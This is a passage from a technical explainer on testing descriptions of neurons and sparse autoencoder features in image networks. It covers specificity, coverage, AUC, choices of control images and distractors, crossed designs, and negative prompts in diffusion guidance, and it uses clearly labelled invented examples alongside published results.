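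The test can also miss a real contribution. Suppose a photograph shows a dog beside a car, and the dog-or-car unit's activation depends on whichever object produces the stronger response. The activations might look like this (invented numbers):

| | Car present | Car removed |
|---|---|---|
| Dog present | 9 | 9 |
| Dog removed | 9 | 1 |

If a unit responds to both dogs and cars, and a photograph contains a dog and a car, removing either has no effect because the other keeps the unit active. A tester who tried only these two edits would conclude that neither object mattered, though removing both would show that they do. A unit that responds to fur would cause the same confusion in a photograph of a dog and a cat on a sofa. Testing combinations solves the problem only if the tester has already thought of the second trigger.

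### LINE's removal test

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested a random selection of units in the last layer before ResNet-50's output. They took photographs that strongly activated each unit and used an image-editing model to remove whatever LINE's description of the unit named. The April 2026 version of their paper used photographs from ImageNet. Removing a carousel or a necklace greatly reduced the activation of the unit with that description, often to nearly zero. Removing or changing a lab coat also reduced its unit's activation substantially.

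The results are less consistent in the paper's larger set of examples. For the necklace unit, the edits mostly succeeded, but the activation rose in two of the five photographs. A revised version of the paper used photographs of scenes and the editor Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, which failed to remove the concept in two images for one unit and one image for another. For a third unit, most edits worked, but the activation rose in one of six cases.

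Zaigrajew and colleagues say that the edited images need manual inspection, and that a failure could come from either the description or the editor. They also note that edited images sometimes differ in resolution from the originals, which they think can artificially lower the activation. They attribute some of the necklace unit's increases to this, but an effect that lowers activations doesn't obviously explain increases.

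The near-zero results still suggest that something in or near the carousel affects the carousel unit's activation, at least in those photographs. But a unit that responds to painted horses or striped canopies would have produced the same drop. The results are also individual examples, so they don't show how often removal lowers the activation across the images that activate a unit.

### Tanaka's reduction method

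Neuroscientists were removing parts of images long before generative editors existed. *Inferotemporal Cortex and Object Vision* (Tanaka, 1996) describes a method for finding what activates a cell in the inferotemporal cortex, a part of the monkey brain involved in recognising objects. Tanaka and his colleagues showed an anaesthetised monkey many model animals and plants while recording from one cell. They then simplified an image of the most effective object step by step, checking the cell's response each time. The simplest image that still produced the maximum response defined the cell's *critical feature*. For one cell, they reduced an image of a water bottle to a vertical ellipse with a downward projection.

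Another cell responded best to a model pear. Its critical feature was a rounded body with a smaller rounded head sticking out towards ten o'clock, joined by a smooth, concave neck. Tanaka and his colleagues then changed one part at a time:

| Change to the image | Effect on the response |
|---|---|
| Only the head or only the body shown | no response |
| Rounded head replaced by a square | response disappeared |
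| Body cut in half | fell by 51% |
| Neck given sharp corners | fell by 78% |
| Neck made straight | fell by 85% |

Changing the width or length of the projection made little difference to the response. We learn much more from these results than we would from removing the whole pear, which would also have stopped the response and made "pear" seem a good description.

The method combines evidence about necessity and sufficiency. If the unit still responds after a simplification, the deleted parts weren't necessary and what remains is sufficient. If the response drops, the last part removed probably mattered. For the fur unit, a tester could replace the dog's head with a plain shape, then remove the legs, and eventually be left with a patch of fur that still activates the unit.

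*A convolutional neural network model of the neural responses of inferotemporal cortex* (Rohit and Chakravarthy, 2011) describes an early attempt to reproduce the method in an artificial network. Rohit and Chakravarthy trained a small network on 12 images from the monkey research and selected units that responded distinctly to one image. Those units' responses fell sharply when the network was shown a reduced version of that image. With only 12 training images, the units may have learned whole pictures, so the result is weak evidence about modern networks.

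The starting image also limits what reduction can find. For the dog-or-car unit, simplifying a picture of a dog might lead to a snout or a patch of fur, but never to a car.

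## Specificity: how often the unit responds to other things

Specificity is how often the unit stays inactive when an image lacks the concept, which equals one minus the false-alarm rate. In the earlier table for the fur unit, 9,480 of the 9,800 photographs without a dog left the unit inactive, so the description "dog" has a specificity of 96.7%.

Statisticians usually pair specificity with sensitivity, which is another name for the response rate. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), a study of language models, uses "sensitivity" slightly differently, to mean the probability that a feature activates on texts similar to those that activate it.

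### Strict specificity and strict necessity

A unit is strictly specific to a concept if f(x) is at or below the threshold for every image x with c(x) = 0. This is equivalent to strict necessity in the population sense:

- Specificity: if an image lacks the concept, the unit is inactive.
- Necessity: if the unit is active on an image, the image contains the concept.

The two statements are contrapositives, so they are either both true or both false. In the table of four cases, both mean that the cell for images that activate the unit but lack the concept is empty.

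Once that cell contains some images, the two measures differ because they divide the same number of false alarms by different totals. The false-alarm rate uses the number of images without the concept, which is usually very large, while one minus coverage uses the number of active images, which may be small.

### High specificity with low coverage

Suppose 100 of the 100,000 images in a collection contain the concept, and the unit has a response rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The unit is then active on 95 images with the concept and 999 without it, so its specificity is 99% but its coverage is only 8.7%. The table repeats the calculation for more common concepts, with the same two rates. All the numbers are invented.

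| Images with the concept | Active, with concept | Active, without concept | Specificity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 999 | 99% | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 990 | 99% | 49% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 900 | 99% | 91% |
| 50,000 | 47,500 | 500 | 99% | 99% |

The AUC would also be the same in every row, because it doesn't depend on how common the concept is either.

The false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.095% for even half of the active images to contain the rarest concept. Showing this at 95% confidence with control images alone would take about 3,150 of them with no false alarms. Fifty controls with no false alarms rule out only rates above 5.8%, and at that rate only 1.6% of the active images would contain the concept.

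Concepts are often this rare in practice. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so each makes up about 0.1% of a balanced set of its images. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) tests how well the features of vision networks pick out single classes from ImageNet and other datasets. Because the classes are so rare, it scores the features by the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots coverage against the response rate as the threshold changes.

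Accuracy, the share of images on which the unit's activity matches whether the concept is present, is a poor measure of specificity. Oikarinen and colleagues found that it mostly reflects the many images that neither contain the concept nor activate the unit. The unit in the first row of the table has an accuracy of 99.0%, but a unit that was never active would get 99.9%.

### Average specificity and near neighbours

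The 999 false alarms in the first row could be scattered among unrelated images. But if the concept is "dog" and the collection contains 999 images of wolves, foxes and cats, the false alarms could also be those images. Average specificity is 99% in both cases, but in the second case the unit responds to every wolf, fox and cat, so its specificity against animals similar to dogs is zero.

This can happen because the average false-alarm rate weights each kind of image by how common it is:

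average false-alarm rate = sum over kinds of image of (share of the images without the concept × false-alarm rate for that kind).

If near neighbours make up 1% of the images without a dog, they can contribute at most one percentage point to the average specificity. In the earlier table for the fur unit, 270 of the 300 images of other furry animals activated it, as did 50 of the 9,500 remaining images. Its specificity for "dog" is therefore 10% against furry animals and 99.5% against everything else. The average is 96.7%, close to the higher figure, because most images without a dog show no other furry animal either.

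Near-neighbour images also help a tester choose between "dog" and "furry animal", because the two descriptions predict different responses to a cat but the same response to a bridge or a teapot.

*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) examined the top images for sparse autoencoder features and found that some features group similar images from different classes, such as Western, California, herring and slaty-backed gulls. If a feature responded to all four species but was described as "herring gull", its average specificity could still be excellent in a collection with few gulls.

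But near neighbours can't replace a broad sample. The unit described earlier, which responds to dogs or cars, would stay inactive on every wolf, fox and cat, so it would appear perfectly specific to dogs unless the sample also included cars.

### Are hidden units object detectors?

By 2020, researchers disagreed about whether the hidden units of image classifiers were specific to objects, partly because they measured selectivity in different ways. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared these measures on the same units. They studied 5,210 units in the last three hidden layers of AlexNet, an influential classifier from 2012, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. Their main measures were:

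- Precision, the share of a unit's 60 top images that belong to one class. This is coverage at a very high threshold. In 2015, Zhou and co-workers had called a unit an object detector if its score was above 0.75.
- Class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS), which is (a − b) / (a + b), where a is the mean activation on one class and b is the mean on all other images.
- Recall with perfect precision, the share of a class's images that activate the unit more than any image from another class does.
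- Maximum informedness, which is the response rate plus specificity minus 1, at the class and threshold that make it largest.

In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. Individual units show how far the two can disagree. Here precision is based on the top 100 images:

| Unit | CCMAS | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| fc7.255 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
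| fc6.1199 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| fc7.31 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| fc6.582 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| conv5.0 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

Across units, the correlation between CCMAS and precision was 0.38, and neither measure correlated above 0.15 with maximum informedness. The class that scored highest for a unit could also differ between measures. Gale and colleagues also generated images to activate each unit as strongly as possible and asked volunteers what they saw. For one unit, the volunteers saw dogs and the photograph that activated it most was of a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest CCMAS was "monitor".

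The stricter measures gave much lower estimates of selectivity. Unit fc7.255, which appears to detect monarch butterflies, had the highest recall at perfect precision in the network, but this was only 0.08. At least one image of something else activated the unit more strongly than 92% of the monarch images did. A single unusual photograph can sharply lower this score, but allowing 5% of the selected images to come from other classes gave similar results.

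Gale and colleagues report that the unit with the highest informedness (0.91, also for monarchs) had a false-alarm rate above 99%, and that no unit had a rate below 96%. Their explanation makes clear that this rate is the share of activating images that don't show a monarch, or one minus coverage. It can't be the share of non-monarch images that activate the unit, because an informedness of 0.91 limits that share to 9%.

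Even then, 99% seems slightly too high. The photographs include 1,241 monarchs, so a 9% false-alarm rate would produce about 65,000 false alarms, and 98% of the active images would lack a monarch. The discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion. Like the unit in the invented example, this one has a high response rate and high specificity but very low coverage, because monarchs make up less than 0.2% of the images.

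A higher threshold increases precision but misses most of the butterflies. For unit fc6.1199, 59 of the 60 images that activate it most strongly show monarchs, but those 59 are only 5% of the monarchs in the set. Another 72 monarchs didn't activate the unit at all.

Gale and colleagues found a similar pattern in units that earlier researchers had identified as bus detectors in two other classifiers, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. Almost every bus image activated these units, but so did between 22% and 97% of the other images, depending on the unit. These figures count any activation above zero, which is a very loose threshold. But even among the 100 images that activated each unit most, at least 40 showed something other than a bus.

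These results are good evidence that the units don't detect the classes the researchers assigned to them. They are weaker evidence that the units aren't specific to anything, because a unit's real concept may not be an ImageNet class. Even if the fur unit responded to all fur and nothing else, it would score badly as a detector of any single dog breed in ImageNet. Gale and colleagues allow for this, suggesting that fc6.1199 responds to unknown features that are more common in monarchs than in other classes.

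### Later evidence from sparse autoencoders

AlexNet is a poor guide to current networks, and researchers now often study sparse autoencoder features, hoping they are more selective than neurons. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested this on features from CLIP and DINOv2, another widely used vision model. They compared the images that activated each feature with human labels for bird attributes, such as a striped belly, and for objects in everyday scenes. They scored each feature by F1, the harmonic mean of coverage and the response rate, so a feature scored well only if both were high.

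Trained autoencoders clearly beat an untrained one, so the matches weren't due to chance alone. But all the autoencoders scored well below classifiers trained on the same CLIP representations to recognise each attribute. CLIP therefore contains information about these attributes that the individual features don't isolate. Letting up to three features represent an attribute together improved the scores, which suggests that some features cover only part of a concept.

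Klotz and colleagues also made pairs of images that differed in one attribute or object. Enlarging one type of autoencoder trained on the bird images improved its match with the labels, but beyond a certain size its features responded less reliably to the edits. A feature can therefore get a good F1 score on photographs by responding to things that merely accompany the concept. The edits left features matched to other attributes largely unchanged, which is some evidence that the features are specific to their attributes.

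*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports a related trade-off on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. Requiring several features to be active at once can remove images from the wrong classes but also from the right one, much as raising the threshold on the monarch unit can.

Both 2026 studies suggest that newer features can carry information about a concept but still be poor detectors of it on their own. Neither repeats Gale and colleagues' comparison, so the studies don't show how much more specific these features are than AlexNet's neurons.

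### How much specificity a description needs

Suppose a unit responds strongly to dogs and weakly to many other things. Some researchers would accept "dog" as a description because it fits the high activations. Others would reject it because they think a description should predict the unit's whole range of activations.

The best argument for concentrating on high activations is that they may carry the reliable information. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) studied concept vectors, which are directions in a network's internal space that stand for a concept, and measured how strongly each small patch of an image activated them. Most patches that showed the concept were hard to distinguish by activation from patches that didn't, but most images with the concept had at least one patch with an unusually high activation.

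Using only those high activations gave an F1 score of 0.83 for detecting concepts in COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. The next best method scored 0.69. Including activations below the top 5–10% of those on the concept made detection worse. To explain this, Goldberg and colleagues argue mathematically that, under certain assumptions, a transformer's attention layers widen the gaps between high activations faster than the gaps between lower ones. On this view, weak false alarms are mostly noise, and including them in a description would make it less useful.

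This is strong evidence that a high threshold can work without missing most of the images that contain the concept. But the main results use vectors fitted to labelled examples of a known concept, and they may not hold for existing units. The monarch unit's high activations, for example, captured only a few of the butterflies.

The case for the whole range is that lower activations also affect what the network does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. They then calculated how much of a channel's total effect came from the images that activated it most:

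| Share of images, from the top | Share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 77% |

The top 100 images have over seven times the effect expected from their number, but they still account for very little of the total. A unit can also respond to different concepts at lower activations. One unit responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so "skiing" would describe much of its behaviour poorly. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, which predicts its activation for every image.

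However, their measure adds up the size of every change, whether the channel helped or hurt the network's prediction, so many small, unsystematic effects could make the lower range look important. The figures may also not carry over to sparse autoencoder features, which are already zero on most images, so setting them to zero on those images changes nothing.

The same question came up in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a discussion of sparse autoencoder features in a language model. One participant argued that weak activations matter when tracing how features affect one another. Suppose one feature combines a Golden Gate Bridge feature with a positive-sentiment feature. Someone who had interpreted the bridge feature only at high activations wouldn't understand the combined feature when the bridge feature was weakly active. A second participant shared this worry and suggested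 that researchers might therefore keep only the clear signals by ignoring activations below about half of a feature's maximum.

Klotz and colleagues use a strict threshold for vision features, counting any activation above zero as a response. They chose it to penalise features that represent one concept at high activations and another at low ones. This is reasonable for judging whether an autoencoder has separated concepts, but it would reject a feature that detects dogs almost perfectly above a certain activation level and responds weakly to other things.

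How specific a unit needs to be depends on what the description is for. Someone using the unit to find dogs can choose a high threshold, provided coverage and the response rate are both good at that threshold. But later layers also receive the unit's lower activations, so an account of what the unit passes on to them has to describe those too. A description such as "dog, at activations above 6" would at least make clear that it covers only the high activations.

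A tester can check whether the false alarms are weak by raising the threshold. In the 100,000-image example, suppose a higher threshold reduces the response rate from 95% to 60% and the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% (these numbers are also invented). The unit is then active on 60 images with the concept and about 10 without it, and coverage rises from 8.7% to 86%. But if cats activate the fur unit as strongly as dogs do, no threshold will separate them, and "dog" is the wrong description even for the highest activations.

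## Choosing control images, distractors and negative prompts

A test can reveal that cats activate the fur unit only if some control images show cats. More generally, control images can rule out a rival description only if they share the feature it describes with the concept images. If the unit responds more to dogs than to bridges, for example, the result fits "fur", "face" and "animal" as well as "dog".

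A second control can rule out features that pass the first. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) looked for sparse autoencoder features involved in spatial reasoning in models that answer questions about images. They first kept features that were active much more often for questions with words such as "left" or "behind" than for ordinary questions. A feature could pass this comparison by responding to the words rather than to the arrangement of the objects, so they replaced the questions with neutral ones, such as "Describe how the items are arranged". About 40% of the features failed this second test.

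### Random photographs, with and without the concept

Kopf and colleagues took CoSy's control photographs from ImageNet or Places365, depending on which dataset they were testing a network on. Ferrando and colleagues drew as many random photographs from the ImageNet test set as they had generated images. Controls like these rule out descriptions unrelated to the unit and expose units that are active on nearly everything.

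Near neighbours barely affect the AUC because they are so rare, as with average specificity. If a unit described as "coffee mug" responded just as strongly to cups, ImageNet's "cup" class would lower the unit's AUC by only 0.0005.

The result can also depend on the image collection. Oikarinen and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that some neurons in the language model BERT look interpretable judging by their top inputs from one dataset, but seem to do something completely different on another. A tester can guard against this by repeating the comparison with photographs from a second source.

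Random photographs may also contain the concept itself, which makes a correct description score too low. In Kopf and colleagues' 2024 check on output units, excluding the target class from the controls made no visible difference to the AUC for true class names, because removing one class in a thousand can't change an AUC by more than about 0.001. Their other score, the difference in mean activation divided by the controls' standard deviation, rose by 2–4% for three networks and by 12% for ViT-B/16. The few photographs of the target class had probably activated the unit strongly enough to inflate the standard deviation.

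Removing images of the concept from the controls matters more when the description is broad. Well over 100 of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, so about 12% of its validation photographs show dogs. With those photographs as controls, even a perfect dog detector would get an AUC of only about 0.94.

The tester needs labels or an object detector to find the photographs that show the concept, and should remove only those. If the concept is "dog", removing every animal to be safe also removes the cats, the only photographs that could have distinguished "dog" from "furry animal".

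### Generated images of other things

CoSy and Ferrando et al. both compare generated concept images with real photographs, so the two sets differ in rendering as well as content. A unit that responds to the smooth textures or centred objects of generated images could score well under any description. To rule this out, the tester can make the controls with the same generator and prompt wording, changing only the noun, for example from "dog" to "teapot".

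Kopf and colleagues' results suggest that rendering is not a large problem on average. In their checks on output units, generated images of randomly chosen classes scored close to 0.5 against photographs. MILAN's descriptions of hidden units averaged between 0.44 and 0.65 across six networks, so generated images don't raise every unit's activation. But each average covers 50 units whose scores varied widely, and some could have responded to rendering.

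Generated controls also help when a unit responds too weakly to generated images, because the weakness then affects both the test images and the controls. With photographs as controls, it would count against the description. The content of the controls still matters. Teapot images, whether generated or photographed, contain no fur, so they can't rule out that a unit responds to fur in general.

### Near neighbours

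Distractor images are controls that resemble the concept images but lack the concept. For "dog", they could show cats, foxes and wolves. They are the best way to test whether a description is too narrow. The fur unit shows how much they can change a score.

Suppose the fur unit activates at 8 on every furry animal and 0 on everything else, and all the generated dogs have fur. Of the random photographs, 5% show dogs, 15% show other furry animals and 80% show neither. The table compares the fur unit with a true dog detector, which activates at 8 on dogs and 0 on everything else. The numbers are invented, and ties count as half.

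| Control images | AUC of "dog" for the fur unit | AUC of "dog" for a dog detector |
|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Random photographs without dogs | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Random photographs without furry animals | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cats, foxes and wolves | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The AUC against a mixed set is the average of the AUCs against each kind of image in it, weighted by how common each kind is:

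AUC = sum over kinds of control image of (share of the controls × AUC against that kind).

In the first row, the dog pictures activate the fur unit more than the 80% of controls without a furry animal do, and as much as the other 20%, so the unit's AUC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. If the furry animals are removed from the controls, the dog pictures always activate the unit more, and the AUC is 1.00. If the controls are all cats, foxes and wolves, every comparison is a tie and the AUC is 0.50.

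How ties are counted can matter a lot. Kopf and colleagues' formula gives ties no credit, so the fur unit would score 0.80 against random photographs and 0 against the cats, foxes and wolves. Exact ties are rare for many neurons but common for sparse autoencoder features, which are zero on most images.

The tester should choose distractors that distinguish between particular rival explanations of the unit. Images of cats separate "dog" from "furry animal", and an image of a fluffy rug separates "furry animal" from "fur". A hairless dog would also be informative, but it belongs among the concept images because it is a dog.

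An AUC below 1.00 against near neighbours doesn't necessarily refute the description, because some wolves look very much like huskies and a reasonable dog detector might respond to them. An AUC near 0.50 against cats would be much harder to reconcile with the description.

Near neighbours can introduce new differences too. If the dogs are on lawns and the wolves are in snow, a unit that responds to lawns would separate them, and the tester might take this as good evidence for the explanation "dog". The dog and wolf images therefore need matching surroundings.

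### The same scene without the concept

The tester can match the surroundings by pairing each concept image with a copy that lacks the concept. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) describes using an image-to-image model to make concept-free versions of class images. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) reports a set of 10,000 image pairs, made with Stable Diffusion, in which only one image of each pair contains a target object.

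These pairs rule out the lawn, the lighting and the rendering as explanations, provided they are the same in both images. But removing the dog also removes its fur, so replacing the dog with a cat is better. The control then tests for both context and a broader concept.

Pairs are also more sensitive than two separate sets when activation varies a lot between scenes. Suppose three scenes give activations of 9, 5 and 3 with the dog, and 7, 3 and 1 without it. The dog raises the activation by 2 every time, but the AUC is only 0.72 because it also compares scenes with the dog to different scenes without it. The tester should report the differences within pairs as well as the AUC.

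### The unit's own top photographs

The photographs that activate a unit most can also serve as controls, which instead test whether the concept images activate the unit just as strongly. The fur unit's 50 top photographs would all show furry animals, so the AUC for "dog" would be 0.50. A true dog detector would also score 0.50, because its top photographs would show dogs.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) used this control for 90 hidden units in ResNet-50, with 50 ImageNet photographs per unit. It evaluated feature visualisations, which are images produced directly from the network by optimisation, without a text description. Its method had an average AUC of 0.56, while two earlier methods scored 0.31 and 0.26. A score of 0.56 is impressive because it means that the artificial images activated the units slightly more than the best photographs did.

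Görgün and colleagues use a unit's 50 top photographs as controls. These are relevant to the unit, unlike CoSy's controls, although Görgün and colleagues say that they follow CoSy's set-up and describe the AUC as a measure of how well a unit distinguishes relevant from irrelevant stimuli. Their control is useful for finding descriptions that name something that activates the unit only moderately. It can't show that a response is specific to the concept, because the controls probably contain the concept too.

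### Why scores from different control sets can't be compared

Kopf and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.96 for INVERT's descriptions of hidden units in ResNet-50, using ordinary photographs as the comparison. Görgün and colleagues report 0.56 for their visualisations in the same network, but their comparison uses the photographs that activate the unit most strongly. Because the comparison images differ, the scores don't show that INVERT's descriptions are better.

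The choice of negative images can even change which of two units scores higher. Suppose a second unit is a noisy dog detector with an AUC of 0.85 against every kind of image without a dog. The fur unit scores higher, at 0.92, when the negatives are random photographs without dogs, but only 0.50 when they are images of cats, foxes and wolves.

A published score should therefore come with the source and number of the controls, how many of them contain the concept, and how many show near neighbours. Separate scores for each kind of control are even better, because readers can use them to work out the score for any mixture but can't recover them from a single average.

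### Crossing two attributes

When two attributes usually appear together, such as dogs and grass, the tester can vary them separately in a *crossed design*. This requires images of all four combinations, ideally the same number of each. Three quantities summarise the mean activations:

- The main effect of the dog is the mean activation on images with a dog minus the mean on images without one.
- The main effect of grass is the mean activation on images with grass minus the mean on images without it.
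- The interaction is the increase from adding a dog to a scene with grass, minus the increase from adding a dog to a scene without grass.

The table shows the results for five hypothetical units, with invented activations:

| What activates the unit | Dog and grass | Dog only | Grass only | Neither | Dog effect | Grass effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
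| Grass | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Each adds some activation | 9 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Only dogs on grass | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Either one is enough | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 4 | −8 |

All five units have an activation of 9 on an image of a dog on grass and 1 on an image with neither a dog nor grass. If the generator draws its dogs on grass and few of the controls show grass, a standard test mostly compares these two cases, so it can't distinguish the units. The main effects identify the first two units, but the last three have identical main effects and differ only in the interaction.

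Many networks set negative activations to zero, and this cutoff alone can produce an interaction between two features. Suppose a dog and grass each add 4 to a unit's input, but the unit becomes active only when the total exceeds 5. The activation is then 3 for a dog on grass and 0 if either or both are missing. "Dog on grass" correctly describes when the unit is active, even though the dog and the grass add to its input independently.

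A design that crossed birds with branches would have been useful for Ferrando and colleagues' branch feature, whose description was about a bird. The two most informative cases would be birds in flight and branches without birds. For the fur unit, the best design crosses dogs and cats with furry and hairless coats. Fur would have a main effect of 8 and "dog" would have none.

Photographs alone rarely provide enough images for every combination. Hairless cats, for example, are much harder to find than furry dogs, especially in the same settings. Photographs of an uncommon combination may also differ in other ways. Many photographs of dogs without grass are taken indoors, so furniture and artificial light replace the grass. Labelled datasets don't solve the problem either. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* points out that COCO labels 80 kinds of object and VOC2007 only 20.

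With artificial images, the tester can show all four combinations of dog and grass, each present or absent, and keep the rest of the scene similar. However, the generator may add grass even when the prompt asks for a dog on bare concrete. The network may also respond unusually to a scene unlike anything in its training data. Even a few real photographs of the rare combination would help the tester check for such unusual responses.

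### Prompts for images without the concept

Researchers use "negative prompt" to mean either an ordinary prompt for an image that lacks the concept, or text describing what the generator should leave out, which it receives as a separate input.

The first kind needs careful wording. If a tester who wants an empty lawn writes "a lawn without a dog", the generator may well draw a dog. People usually caption photographs with what is in them, so generators are probably trained on few dogless pictures with the word "dog" in the caption. The word is therefore strongly associated with dogs, and adding "without" does little to counter that.

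The text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers for the generator, is probably not the only reason image generators mishandle negation. Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026), in *NegT2IBench*, cite evidence that models in the CLIP family perform near chance on captions with negation. But when they gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 an encoder that other researchers had trained to handle negation, the generator's accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%.

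Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, measured how often this kind of prompt fails. They wrote pairs of prompts, one asking for a concept and one excluding it, and gave them to six generators. Three automatic checkers estimated how strongly the concept appeared in each image. Depending on the generator, the concept appeared under both prompts in 8–19% of the pairs, and the exclusion only partly suppressed it in another 9–25%.

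These percentages may understate the problem. In most of the remaining pairs, the concept was too weak even when the prompt asked for it, so the pair was a poor test of negation. The average difference in the checkers' scores would be 1 if exclusion worked perfectly and 0 if it had no effect. It was at most 0.038 for the three open-weights generators and about 0.09 for GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image. Gautam and colleagues caution that these scores also reflect the checkers' limitations, though a human study supported the finding that excluded concepts often persist.

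The experiment compares "a desk with a lamp" to "a desk without a lamp", but doesn't include plain "a desk". Desks often have lamps, so some might have appeared anyway. The results therefore show that excluding an object often fails, but not how much more often the object appears than if the prompt had never mentioned it.

Negated attributes are also difficult for image generators. Elfatairy and colleagues tested eleven generator configurations on prompts such as "a non-red cup", where the cup had to be present but not red. Accuracy on colour fell from 85.0% for positive prompts to 31.3% for negated ones, but accuracy on whether two objects were near each other barely changed. For 41.5% of all the statements that the generators got wrong, the image showed exactly what the prompt had ruled out.

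A control prompt is therefore safer when it names what the image should show. "A blue cup" is better than "a non-red cup", and "an empty lawn" is better than "a lawn without a dog". For a near neighbour of a dog, the tester can ask for a cat.

### The generator's negative-prompt input

The second kind of negative prompt works inside the generator. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes some of it at each step, using a network that predicts the noise from the current image and a prompt. To make the image follow the prompt more closely, most generators use *classifier-free guidance*, which combines two predictions:

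guided prediction = ε(empty) + s × (ε(prompt) − ε(empty)).

Here ε(prompt) is the prediction with the user's prompt, ε(empty) is the prediction with an empty prompt, and s is the guidance scale, often around 7.5. A scale above 1 exaggerates the prompt's effect on the prediction.

A negative prompt replaces the empty one. As *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) notes, it does so in both places:

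guided prediction = ε(negative) + s × (ε(prompt) − ε(negative)).

*Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) uses an equivalent form that makes the effect easier to see:

guided prediction = ε(prompt) + (s − 1) × (ε(prompt) − ε(negative)).

The generator starts with the prediction for the user's prompt and shifts it further away from the negative prompt. If the negative prompt is "dog", it shifts the prediction away from images of dogs.

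The difficulty is that "dog" also affects the prediction for things that often accompany dogs. Suppose the user's prompt is "a park", and we can measure how strongly each prediction pushes the image towards showing a dog or grass. With invented numbers and s = 7.5, the result might be:

| Prediction | Push towards a dog | Push towards grass |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt "a park" | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Empty prompt | 0.1 | 0.2 |
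| Negative prompt "dog" | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Guided, with the empty prompt | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| Guided, with the negative prompt "dog" | −3.6 | 2.1 |

Ordinary guidance exaggerates the slight association between parks and dogs. The negative prompt reverses that association, as intended, but also weakens the guidance towards grass by more than half. If the tester used the two images as a pair, a unit that responds to grass could appear to respond to dogs.

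Some methods keep the empty prompt and subtract a separate term for the unwanted concept. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) gives this version:

guided prediction = ε(prompt) − λ × (ε(negative) − ε(empty)),

where λ sets the strength. It still reduces the push towards grass in the example, because "dog" pushes towards grass more than the empty prompt does.

A constant strength can also be excessive, because it applies even when the image would not have shown a dog anyway. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024) adjusts the strength at each step, based on the estimated probability that the image contains the unwanted concept. But *Concept Removal Guidance* warns that strengthening this method's effect typically increases the risk of damaging content that should stay.

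The effect of a negative prompt also depends on when the generator applies it. *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025) summarises earlier work on image generators, which found that negative prompts remove a feature when applied in the middle steps but have little effect when applied only in the late steps. Applying them only in the early steps can introduce a feature that the image would otherwise have lacked.

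The two 2026 benchmarks test negation within the prompt itself, so their failure rates don't apply to the separate negative-prompt input. Elfatairy and colleagues mention two smaller benchmarks that do use this input, one with 200 prompt pairs and the other with 100 prompts. A tester who relies on a negative prompt should therefore measure how often it works for their generator and concept.

### Checking that the concept is absent

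The tester needs to confirm that the controls lack the concept, however they were produced, and can't rely on the prompt for this. If 15% of the supposedly dog-free images contained a dog, a perfect dog detector would have an AUC of only about 0.93, and the tester might reject a correct description.

The check should be independent of the generator. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* uses a separate object detector, OWL-ViT, to verify its 10,000 pairs. As a made-up example, suppose 20% of a set of controls contain a dog, and a detector flags 95% of those and no others. After the tester removes the flagged images, about 1.2% of the remaining controls contain a dog.

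The checker should also be independent of the network that contains the unit. If the unit belongs to CLIP and CLIP also checks the images, both could make the same mistakes. Using the unit's own activation as the check is even worse. A tester who discards controls because they strongly activate the "dog" unit will also discard any cat images that do so, and the description will get an excellent score no matter what the unit responds to.

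A vision-language model can check the images, but the tester should ask it whether the concept is present, not whether it is absent. Elfatairy and colleagues compared the two wordings for eight models, using 600 images with human labels. For a prompt about a non-wooden bench, for example, the two questions were whether the bench is wooden and whether it is non-wooden. All eight models agreed less with people when asked about absence. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, fell by 0.013 to 0.188. Gautam and colleagues also asked their checkers only about positive concepts.

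Elfatairy and colleagues' own checker used object detection and measurements instead of questions. Its agreement with the human majority was 0.72, slightly below the 0.74 of the best vision-language model. When a relation such as "behind" is unclear, the checker counts it as absent. For control images, the tester should instead discard anything unclear, since keeping a control with an unnoticed dog in it does more harm than losing a usable control.

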